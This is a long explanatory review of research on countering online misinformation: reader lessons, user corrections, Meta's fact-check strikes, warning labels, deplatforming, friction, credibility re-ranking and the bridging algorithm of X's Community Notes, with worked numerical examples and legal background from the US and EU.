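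The lesson with the reminder widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on topics people said were unfamiliar, but barely at all on familiar ones. An accuracy prompt made no clear difference on familiar or unfamiliar topics, perhaps because thinking harder does little to help people who know nothing about the subject. However, a language model wrote all the false claims, and 15% of people in the groups that had to study the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups. Guo and colleagues did not test how long the benefit lasts.

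People may not need rules to tell true headlines from false ones. In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which people reported basing only 6% of their judgements about headlines on a rule they could describe. Instead of teaching rules, the researchers gave participants examples of true and false headlines to study, then had them classify others with immediate feedback. This improved discernment in two of three experiments. In the other, the headlines got harder as the training went on and participants earned badges for good scores, which may have discouraged them by making their decline obvious. Reversing the order helped. Feedback was also decisive in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but few feeds provide it.

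### Better judgement or more doubt

A lesson can reduce belief in false claims by making people doubt everything. Suppose someone sees 1,000 items, of which 20 are false, and a lesson makes them five percentage points less likely to accept any item. They will believe 1 fewer false item (5% of 20) and 49 fewer true ones (5% of 980). Their discernment is unchanged, since belief in both kinds fell equally. The lesson is worthwhile only if believing one falsehood does more harm than missing 49 truths. A lesson that reduced belief in false items alone by five points would also prevent 1 false belief, but without reducing belief in true items.

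The trade-off is better for people who see a lot of misinformation, such as the most exposed Facebook users in 2020. If 140 of the 1,000 items were false, the first lesson would prevent 7 false beliefs but also 43 true ones. That may be acceptable for dangerous medical claims, but the lesson is hard to justify for the average reader, who Pfänder and Altay found already errs slightly towards doubt.

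Researchers can also mistake doubt for better judgement. Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, warn that the usual measure of discernment mixes the two. A trusting reader might accept 90% of true items and 61% of false ones, then take a lesson that makes her more sceptical of every item, so that she accepts 78% and 41%. The usual measure subtracts the second rate from the first, so her discernment appears to rise from 29 points to 37. But under the bell-curve model that psychologists use to separate judgement from caution, her ability to tell true from false has not changed. If she saw 1,000 items, 20 of them false, she would believe 4 fewer false items and about 118 fewer true ones after the lesson.

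In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach manipulation techniques, using a method that separates general scepticism from the ability to tell true from false. The games had made players more sceptical of news in general without improving that ability. A 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checks and media literacy tips reduced false beliefs but also increased scepticism. In a third study, a warning about emotional manipulation improved discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt.

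Part of the problem may be that honest publishers use the same techniques. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite an analysis of 141,208 COVID-19 headlines from reputable outlets, in which 52% evoked negative feelings and only 18% were neutral. Readers who treat emotional language as a sign of falsehood will reject a good deal of accurate pandemic news.

The side effect isn't inevitable. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which prebunking helped people tell true from false, though Sander van der Linden, one of the method's leading advocates, is a co-author. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment, belief in true claims was almost identical in every group. The reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood may still be a sensible precaution. When they gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the lesson without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while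 its ratings of false ones did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher than before and false ones lower.

### Corrections in the comments

Stöckel and colleagues tested user corrections on about 6,600 people in Britain, Italy and Germany. Each person saw nine posts, some with critical comments underneath, and said how accurate they thought each one was and whether they would like or share it. Corrections reduced belief in false posts, or willingness to like or share them, in 25 of 29 comparisons. They worked about as well on people who were inclined to agree with the false post as on others.

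It made no clear difference whether a correction had many likes, came from several people or linked to a fact-check. Corrections also didn't work consistently better on more reflective people. Stöckel and colleagues infer that readers don't weigh a correction carefully, and that it influences them mainly because it casts doubt on the post and is the last thing they read.

That would explain why wrong corrections work too. Comments disputing true posts lowered belief in those posts in all but one of the conditions tested. In Germany this happened even when the post carried the logo of a well-known news outlet. Under a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report that an autumn wave of illness was filling hospitals, for example, a commenter dismissed the story as a fairy tale.

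Since most news is true, even fairly careful commenters could do more harm than good. If they disputed half of the 20 false items in the earlier example and only 5% of the 980 true ones, readers would see 10 good corrections and 49 bad ones. Nobody knows the real proportions, but a lack of confidence does not reliably stop people from making corrections. In a German survey by Stöckel and colleagues, 15% of people who doubted their ability to correct false information said they corrected it often or most of the time, compared with 23.5% of those who felt able to.

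The benefit of a good correction is also modest. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed false posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Corrections lowered belief and willingness to share by between 0.01 and 0.17 points on a four-point scale, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The effects were smallest in the United Kingdom, where few participants believed the posts to begin with. In both studies people judged posts with the comments in front of them, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

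A correction can also spread the claim it disputes, because X ranks posts higher when they are predicted to get replies, whatever those replies say. Most Germans in the survey would accept this, since 73% said, when asked to choose, that correcting false information is more important than limiting how many people see it.

### Changing whom people follow

People could avoid a lot of misinformation by unfollowing the accounts that spread it, but they rarely do. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024), in *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Each month, 99.5% of these connections survived. At that rate, about 94% would last a year. Users were 31% more likely to unfollow other accounts than to unfollow these misinformation spreaders.

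The same group then tried adding a good source instead of removing a bad one. For *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), Kurek, Budak and colleagues bought ads on X in February 2025 aimed at followers of five prominent spreaders of health misinformation. The ads invited them to follow either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of women scientists who explain health research. The ads appeared 28,582 times and drew 296 clicks. Those Nerdy Girls, the only account whose new followers the researchers could count, gained three, at about $164 each.

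The experiment shows that this kind of ad is a bad way to change whom people follow. It is less clear whether the audience was unusually stubborn, because a click rate of about 1% is normal for ads on X, and many people said in a follow-up survey that they generally avoid acting on ads.

### Readers or their surroundings

Philosophers disagree about whether to improve readers or the environment they read in. Boyd Millar argues that education would achieve so little that it would hardly justify the cost. He thinks social media exploits weaknesses that people can't be expected to overcome on their own, such as the illusory truth effect. He would rather use laws and incentives to create an environment in which ordinary people don't regularly form wild false beliefs. Tanya de Villiers-Botha adds that people who pick up falsehoods from Google are mostly not to blame, because they can't see how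 it ranks its results.

Others, including Michel Croce and Tommaso Piazza, think education is more promising. The argument for starting with education is that users create much of the problem by posting and resharing, so changing a platform's rules without changing its users' habits doesn't address the cause. Regina Rini, for instance, has proposed that Facebook give users a public reputation score based on how often they share disputed stories, but someone with an excellent score could still mislead people by sharing selectively.

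Structural remedies also require somebody to decide what is false. Fact-checkers sometimes disagree about ambiguous claims, and governments and companies may be tempted to suppress criticism. Some remedies depend on readers' skills, since a more varied feed may only confuse people who can't weigh one source against another. On this view, lessons should teach more than how to spot bad websites, including how platforms select posts, how people's biases mislead them, and how a joke meant for friends can look like a serious claim to strangers.

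The main objection to training and prompting readers is that it places the burden on individuals, who have the least time and information. Every reader would have to learn to cope with a feed that its owner could redesign once. Even well-trained readers cannot solve some problems. Checking credentials would not have helped much against the tobacco industry, whose supporters included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Readers also cannot evaluate studies that a propagandist has left out. Voluntary lessons may miss the people who need them most, because people tend to overestimate their ability to spot false news.

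The field experiments support Millar on ads, but a 30-second video is a poor test of what years of schooling could do. The two approaches also overlap, since a platform that showed accuracy prompts every day would be changing people's surroundings to change their habits. Altay, Andı and colleagues think measures by platforms and institutions are likely to achieve much more than users can, though their experiment tested only what users can do.

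## Removing, demoting and labelling posts

Platforms control the feed, so they can act on posts in ways that readers can't. Moderation means removing, demoting or labelling posts under the platform's own rules or the law. Removal takes a post down, and a ban does the same to an account. Demotion moves a post lower in people's feeds so that fewer people see it. Labelling adds a warning or missing context to a post without moving it.

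A platform also needs a way to decide which posts to act on. It can judge individual claims, or judge sources by their record. It can also change the ranking rule for every post without judging either, as Li and Gao's threshold rule would.

| What the platform acts on | What it needs to know | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Whether the claim is false | After somebody has checked it |
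| A source | How often the source has been wrong | At once, if the source has a record |
| The ranking rule | Which signals tend to go with falsehood | Before anyone posts |

In Southport, anyone judging the claim had little evidence until the police said the next day that the name was false. A rule about sources could have slowed the spread of posts from the large accounts that repeated the name, if those accounts had a record of falsehoods, but it might have missed the user who first posted it. A new ranking rule would have applied from the first minute, but it would have treated a true post with the same predicted reactions in the same way.

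### How Meta's strikes work

In December 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, began working with outside fact-checkers, as *Community Notes* (2025) recounts. The system it built judges claims first and then uses those judgements against sources. Meta ended it in the United States in 2025, but Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025) describes how it continues elsewhere:

1. Meta's software, its users or the fact-checkers themselves pick out a suspicious post.
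2. A fact-checker rates it, for example as false, altered, partly false or missing context.
3. Meta labels the post and near-identical copies, and may demote them if the rating is one of the first three.
4. If an account repeatedly posts material rated false or altered, Meta demotes everything it posts for 90 days. Pages, groups and websites also lose the right to advertise and earn money.

Meta doesn't publish the number of strikes that triggers the last step. A Facebook employee told a journalist in 2020 that it was two in 90 days. The penalty first applied to Pages and websites, then to groups, and from May 2021 to individual users, according to Meta's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021).

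In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) checked whether Facebook downranked groups and websites that repeatedly shared flagged articles. They had no figures for views, so they counted likes, shares and comments. When a website had two or more flagged articles within 90 days, its engagement per article was typically 41% to 47% lower than at other times. Engagement fell by 31% for groups, or by 16% for those that had publicly complained about the penalty.

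The penalty didn't reform the groups that complained. About 10% of their links led to unreliable websites both before and after they heard from Facebook. Penalised groups' total engagement didn't fall over 2021 either. Total engagement with the websites fell from mid-2020, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no such penalty. Ordinary users may respond better to penalties. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes don't break the rules again within 60 days. However, those strikes are for other offences, and many of these users might have followed the rules without a penalty.

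The system also has gaps. A group's administrator can cancel a strike by deleting the post, even though most of its audience has probably seen it by then. Under a rule of two strikes in 90 days, an outlet that fact-checkers catch once every 100 days never becomes a repeat offender. Vincent and colleagues suggest counting a deleted post as half a strike and looking back over longer periods.

For people who publish falsehoods for profit, losing income should hurt more than losing reach. What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examined 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checker, had checked at least ten times. Of these, 51 had at some point belonged to a Facebook programme that pays publishers. Of the pages Meta suspended from payment, 84% got back in, and Meta lifted more than half of the suspensions within a month. It invited the most fact-checked page,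 with 464 checks, to join its newest programme. What to Fix, which campaigns on this subject, knew only one fact-checker's ratings, and Meta may have cancelled some of them for good reasons. Still, some suspensions lasted only two days, which is hard to reconcile with a 90-day penalty.

### What labels do to the posts without them

Warning labels work fairly well on the posts that carry them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. If 30 people in 100 would believe a false headline without a label, about 22 would believe it with one. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, labels reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

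Evidence from real platforms supports this. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a page by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites a Meta report that at least 53% of its European users who are about to share a flagged post decide not to when they see the warning. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes people who would have changed their minds anyway. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, by Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, provides a better test. One researcher spent 18 months inside the fact-checking unit of the news agency AFP and recorded 944 false stories that came up for review. Fact-checking reduced the stories' reach on Facebook, though part of the reduction may have come from users' own behaviour rather than demotion, as Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* explains.

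But labels also affect the posts without them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 Americans which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines were stamped "FALSE", people would consider sharing 16.1% of those, but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Some readers had taken a missing stamp as a sign of approval.

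This can be perfectly rational. Suppose fact-checkers examine a share c of all headlines and stamp every false one they examine. A true headline never gets a stamp, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c. A missing stamp therefore multiplies the odds that a headline is true by

1 / (1 − c)

Pennycook and colleagues told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. That makes the multiplier 4, so participants were right to trust unstamped headlines more. On a platform where checkers reach 5% of posts, the multiplier is about 1.05, and a missing label is almost no evidence that a post is true. The danger is that readers overestimate how much checkers cover. In an earlier experiment that did not state the proportion checked, 21.5% of those asked thought that headlines without a warning had passed a check.

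If both effects stayed the same size however many headlines were labelled, labels would have to cover about a third of false headlines to reduce their total sharing. That threshold is probably too high, since readers who see few labels should infer less from a missing one. Pennycook and colleagues also found that stamping checked true headlines "TRUE" solved the problem, because a missing stamp then plainly meant "not checked". But this gives fact-checkers far more to do, because most posts are true.

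Labels for AI-generated images seem to have a similar side effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which such labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. The labels also made people more receptive to false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled images.

Labels on sources have had less effect. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested credibility ratings for news sites in people's feeds and search results. After three weeks, the ratings had produced no detectable average change in how much unreliable news people read, and they had not corrected popular false beliefs. A vague warning can even do harm. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, a banner about the reputation of sources at the top of a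 results page lowered the average trust rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47.

### Banning accounts

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter banned Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) tracked more than 500,000 users in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*. The bans reduced the misinformation spread by the banned accounts and also by people who had followed them. The researchers can't say how large the effect was because the attack itself changed what people posted that week. Many other users who spread misinformation left Twitter voluntarily.

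Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked the political slant of the news sites that survey respondents linked to. Respondents linked to more extreme sites immediately after the bans, but moved back towards the centre over the following year. Similar users of Reddit, a discussion site, showed no such long-term change. Conservative respondents were less likely to stay active on Twitter, so part of the shift could be due to who left.

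Twitter's campaign against vaccine misinformation went worse. Twitter began removing the misinformation in December 2020, and in March 2021 it announced a ban for accounts with five strikes. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets and found that the share from vaccine-sceptical communities rose from roughly 25% before the policies to 60% by the end of 2022. The most prominent American sceptics posted proportionally less, but anyone on Twitter can repost anyone, so people who lost one source could easily find the same material from accounts connected to it.

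The share of sceptical tweets can rise without sceptics posting more. It would also have gone from 25% to 60% if sceptics had posted as much as before and everyone else had posted 78% less, perhaps because most people had been vaccinated and lost interest. Broniatowski and colleagues compared the figures with earlier trends and are careful not to say that the removals caused the rise. Their results show that the policy failed to stop the sceptics' share from rising, but it might have risen more without the policy.

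Moderation measures may work better in combination. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) modelled how false stories spread on Twitter, where several accounts with large followings had amplified one story after another. They estimated that fact-checks, prompts and bans on repeat offenders could together cut misinformation in people's feeds by 50%. This estimate comes from a simulation, and the vaccine case shows how people on a real network can get around bans.

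### Making people wait

Platforms can also add friction, which makes sharing a post more trouble for everyone, for example through a delay or an extra click. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022), in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party and found that each additional click substantially reduced sharing. A fact-check reduced sharing by about 45%, whether people were required to read it or could choose to.

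Friction applies to every post, so it requires no judgement about truth, but it also doesn't target falsehoods. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, simulated a network in which sharing became harder. The simulated users shared less, but the average quality of what they shared did not necessarily improve. It improved significantly when the delay included something to learn, such as a short quiz on what misinformation is (University of Copenhagen, 2025). *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* supports this idea with an experiment in which people who had to explain their verdict on a headline became less willing to share false news, but no less willing to share true news.

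Friction can also affect one political side more than the other, even when the design doesn't mention politics. In October 2020 Twitter changed its interface to make users think before they reposted. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined over 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that sharing fell overall, but significantly more for left-wing outlets.

### Ranking by credibility

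Some researchers propose putting a term for credibility into the ranking itself. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, start from the order the platform has chosen and rearrange it to make this quantity as small as possible:

α·D − Σ q·c

Here, c is a post's credibility, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that the reader scrolls far enough to see it. D is the total number of places posts have moved from the platform's order, and α sets the penalty for each move.

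Suppose a feed has three posts with credibilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, in that order, and the reader's chances of reaching the three places are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. The best solution keeps all three posts but reorders them. When α is 0.05, it swaps the first two, and when α is 0.03, it moves the post with credibility 0.2 to the bottom.

The method doesn't need access to the platform's own scores, so it could run in a browser extension that readers choose to install. The difficulty is c, which Bayiz and colleagues define as the probability that a random human rater would find the post free of misinformation. They estimate it using X's Community Notes and a language model that compares the post with news articles. A false claim that most raters believe would therefore score well. A new falsehood might also score well if the first article the model finds is one like Channel3 Now's.

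### When most of the flags are wrong

Nobody can read every post, so platforms use software to find the false ones. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts are false, and that a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 950 false posts and 4,950 true ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. The share is this low, even though the detector classifies 95% of posts correctly, because there are 99 true posts for every false one.

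A platform could respond in several ways. The first row below follows from the numbers just given, and the others need some invented ones.

| Rule | False posts caught | True posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| A person reviews each flag | 855 | 495 | 63% |
| Higher threshold | 600 | 495 | 55% |
| All posts by repeat offenders | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |
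| Detector on repeat offenders only | 380 | 80 | 83% |

The reviewer decides correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. At five minutes a post, reviewing the 5,900 flags would take about 490 hours, or a working week for twelve people, and some of the posts would have finished spreading by then. With the higher threshold, a post needs a higher score to be flagged, so the detector catches 60% of false posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of true ones. It misses 400 falsehoods instead of 50.

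The last two rows assume that repeat offenders write 2,000 of the posts and that a fifth of those are false. Acting against everything they post is a blunt rule, since four fifths of it is true. Applying the detector only to these accounts raises the share of flagged posts that are actually false from 16% to 83%, because falsehood is more common there. However, this misses the 600 false posts from everybody else, including accounts with no record.

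How many mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged post. Moving 495 true posts down a few places does little damage, but deleting them would do much more. Wrong labels fall somewhere in between. Studies reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) found that wrong labels can make people trust accurate content less.

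### The case against moderation

The calculation depends on knowing which posts are false, and official bodies are sometimes wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization declared it a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later abandoned that position. From February to May 2021 Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made, then stopped as investigations into its origin continued.

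Mill's first reason for tolerating dissent was that the suppressed opinion may be true. He also thought that mistaken opinions often contain part of the truth. For example, many people wildly exaggerated the dangers of COVID-19 vaccines, but some of the vaccines did have rare, serious side effects. And he argued that people are justified in relying on a belief only if others have been free to attack it. Suppose that 90% of doctors endorse a treatment online if it works and 50% if it doesn't. A patient who sees nearly all of them endorse it has evidence that it works. If the platform removes the critics' posts, she sees unanimous support whether or not the treatment works, so she can't learn anything from the doctors' agreement.

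Removal can also reduce users' trust in a platform. Harris argues that heavy-handed moderation may worsen some of the harms it is supposed to prevent. This is plausible, since someone who already suspects a cover-up may see the removal of posts about it as further evidence, much as Onoda dismissed each new proof that the war was over as another trick.

Politicians will also want to use this power. In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress that officials in the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19. Five months later he ended Meta's American fact-checking programme, a decision that Indicator, a publication about online deception, calls "a sop to the Trump administration". Both accounts may be fair, and a company that yields to pressure from one government can also yield to the next.

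Finally, moderation mostly misses claims that are true but misleading. The *Chicago Tribune*'s headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination was accurate, so "missing context" is probably the harshest rating it could have received. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* states that the company generally labels such posts without limiting their distribution. Yet Allen and colleagues estimate that such stories did far more to discourage vaccination than flagged falsehoods did.

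Several of these objections apply to removal much more than to the alternatives. A label adds to the argument, and Mill wanted false opinions answered. Demotion is harder to classify, because a post ranked so low that nobody sees it has in effect been removed. But a ranked feed has to put some posts above others, and a platform that refuses to consider accuracy still decides what people see, based on how it predicts they will react. This is a good argument against the view that the present feed is neutral, though it doesn't make the platform a competent judge of truth.

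Mill's exception for speech to an angry mob suggests another reply. Where a false claim could get someone hurt within hours, a platform can slow its spread while the police check it, and restore its reach if it proves true. A true claim slowed by mistake is then delayed by some hours. For news, that delay is a real loss, but a smaller one than permanent removal, and no official's judgment is final.

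Harris favours moderation that extends users' agency instead of replacing it, preferably through collaboration. Labels that include reasons would fit this description, as would credibility rankings that readers can switch on, adjust or ignore. These tools leave the evidence in view and give people less reason to suspect a cover-up. But they rely on people choosing to use them, and those who follow the worst sources are probably the least likely to do so.

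### Who decides now

In the United States, the companies decide whether to remove, demote or label posts. After Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2025, Meta stopped demoting fact-checked posts for American users, except for certain hoaxes, and stopped giving strikes to American accounts. It replaced the fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes, which carry no penalties. Meta says that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did, but they appear on different posts. Of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, Indicator found a note on only 3.0%, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta has since announced that it will extend the notes to sixteen Latin American countries.

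The change also threatens the fact-checkers' income. In 2024 Meta was one of their two largest sources of revenue, and 7.8% of the organisations depended on it almost entirely. Meta still has a misinformation policy, but as of June 2026 it did not define misinformation, according to Loyola University Chicago. Meta writes in the policy that "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute".

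The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators more say over how platforms moderate posts, though it doesn't ban false claims. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to things like elections and public health, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and submit to independent audits. All but the smallest platforms must also give users reasons for removing or demoting their posts and a way to appeal. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

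The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these offences involved false posts. A separate investigation, opened in December 2023, covers how X handles manipulated information, and in January 2026 the Commission extended it to the risks of X's recommendation system. EU DisinfoLab's *Regulatory challenges and gaps in addressing systemic platform abuse* (2025), which draws on cases collected by partner organisations, blames persistent manipulation on rules that are "clearly defined but poorly enforced".

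An EU code of conduct adds more specific promises, including one to stop paying people who repeatedly spread disinformation, but companies can leave it. X has done so, and Meta and Google have withdrawn from key measures on payment, according to Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?*

American law gives the government much less power to restrict false posts. The First Amendment protects most false statements, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the court also treated a platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as expression protected by the First Amendment, though it sent the cases back to lower courts. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and over removals made in good faith.

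Officials may criticise a platform's choices but may not coerce it. The Supreme Court left open when criticism becomes coercion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about the Biden administration's contacts with platforms. It dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. Under these rulings, a federal law ordering platforms to demote false claims would probably be struck down, but one requiring them to disclose what they demote might have a better chance.

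## Crowd-written notes that need agreement across political divides

A platform that doesn't want to judge claims itself can leave the judgement to its users. One method is bridging, which rewards content that gets approval from people who usually disagree with one another. In a simple vote on a political question, the larger side would usually win. X uses bridging to decide which Community Notes appear under posts.

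Unlike a majority vote, bridging depends on who approves a note as well as how many people do. The argument for it is that it restores some of the independence that pooled judgements need. Party loyalty makes many people err in the same direction, but loyalty to one side can't explain why both sides approve a note. They may approve it because it is right. Their agreement doesn't prove that, though, since people who disagree about politics can share a mistake.

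### From draft to display

Twitter started the project in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note qualified if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. On 28 February 2022 the company replaced that rule with bridging, which its researchers set out in *Birdwatch* (2022). The process now runs like this:

1. People whose accounts are at least six months old can sign up as contributors. They begin by rating notes, and may write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the final outcome.
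2. A contributor writes a note on a post that seems misleading. Others rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
3. Every hour, software fits a model to all the ratings and gives each note a score.
4. A note that scores at least 0.40 and passes some further checks appears under the post for everyone. The rest remain visible only to contributors.
5. New ratings can change the outcome until two weeks after the note was written, when X locks it.

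Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current form of the main model, which predicts how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generous this rater tends to be. The two f terms are the rater's and the note's positions on a single line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score, which measures only the approval that the raters' generosity and viewpoints don't explain.

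The software receives no information about anyone's politics. It infers the positions from who has agreed with whom, and in practice negative values correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. It picks the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so when either could account for a note's approval, the model attributes the approval mostly to viewpoint. A note must also have an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

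X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm, and 99.7% of its results matched X's.

### Two notes with 90% approval

Suppose the same 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are on the left (f_u = −1) and ten are on the right (f_u = +1). For simplicity, let μ + i_u be 0.2 for everyone, and ignore the penalties.

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
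|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.3 | −0.5 | No |
| Note B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 | Yes |

Both notes have 90% approval, so both would have passed the old majority rule. For Note A, the model has to predict 1 on the left and 0 on the right:

- Left: 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1
- Right: 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.3, so f_n = −0.5. For Note B, the model must predict 0.9 on both sides, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.7. Another thousand favorable ratings from the left would not help Note A, because the model already predicts those ratings. The penalties lower both scores somewhat but don't change either outcome.

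This calculation doesn't measure whether a note is true. Suppose Note A correctly points out that a right-wing politician made up a crime figure, but the ten raters on the right reject it because they like him. X then hides a true note. Suppose Note B falsely states that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. People of all political views have heard that they can, so X shows the note. Bridging filters out mistakes that follow the political divide but not ones that both sides share. Recruiting more raters wouldn't stop X from showing Note B unless some of them knew the claim was false or checked the source.

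### How good the notes are, and what they do

The notes that researchers have checked were mostly accurate. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. That result may not generalize, because vaccines have good public sources and the study appeared in 2024, before language models wrote any notes. Many notes also rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, reports that professional fact-checks are the third most common reference in notes proposed on X.

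Notes also reduce the spread of the posts they correct. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. Other estimates of the fall in reposts go as high as 62%, and the people who wrote the posts become roughly twice as likely to delete them. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which notes also had side effects, increasing anger in the replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%.

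These percentages apply only once the note appears, and notes usually appear late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) puts the median delay after the post at more than 15 hours. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 65.7. Some notes take days, which raises the averages above the medians, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two averages.

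By any of these figures, most of the audience has already seen the post when the note appears. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a post reaches 80% of its audience within 15 hours. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that appears at 15 hours and cuts the remaining 20% of reposts by 46% reduces the total by about 9%. The same 46% cut would reduce the total by 23% if the note appeared when half the reposts had happened.

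In Southport, a note that took 15 hours would probably have appeared before the riot, and one that took 26 hours might have appeared as it began. A crisis also produces far more posts than usual, and ISD concludes that the system handles the increase badly.

Reusing notes can save time, since false claims often come back. X already does this for matching images and videos. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a rival network, for 340 claims that had received notes on X, and found 140 of them. For nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts, a suitable note already existed when the post went up. But more than a quarter of the matches made by software were wrong, and a true note under the wrong post can mislead people.

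### Why most notes never appear

X shows only about 9% of the notes that people write. By one count, 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. Some of the notes that aren't shown are bad, and some argue that the post needs no correction, but many are still waiting for enough ratings.

The penalty on i_n makes the wait longer. Laprevotte shows that its effect is the same as adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit:

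i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and r is how far those ratings exceed, on average, what each rater's generosity and viewpoint predict. Suppose 80% of raters on each side find a note helpful, and the baseline is 0.2 as before. Then r is 0.6, and the note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. In June 2026, 54% of the notes that still had no verdict had fewer than ten ratings.

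The formula also allows a mildly favourable rating to lower a note's score. If the nineteenth rater chooses "somewhat helpful", that rating exceeds the baseline by 0.3, but the score falls from 0.400 to 0.396, below the threshold.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had passed every check except the score. About a third would qualify if they kept getting similar ratings, but many never will. Of the older notes in that group, 44% received no further ratings that counted after their first day. Waiting for more ratings is reasonable because a few early ones may come from friends or be favorable by chance. In late 2025, X added a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

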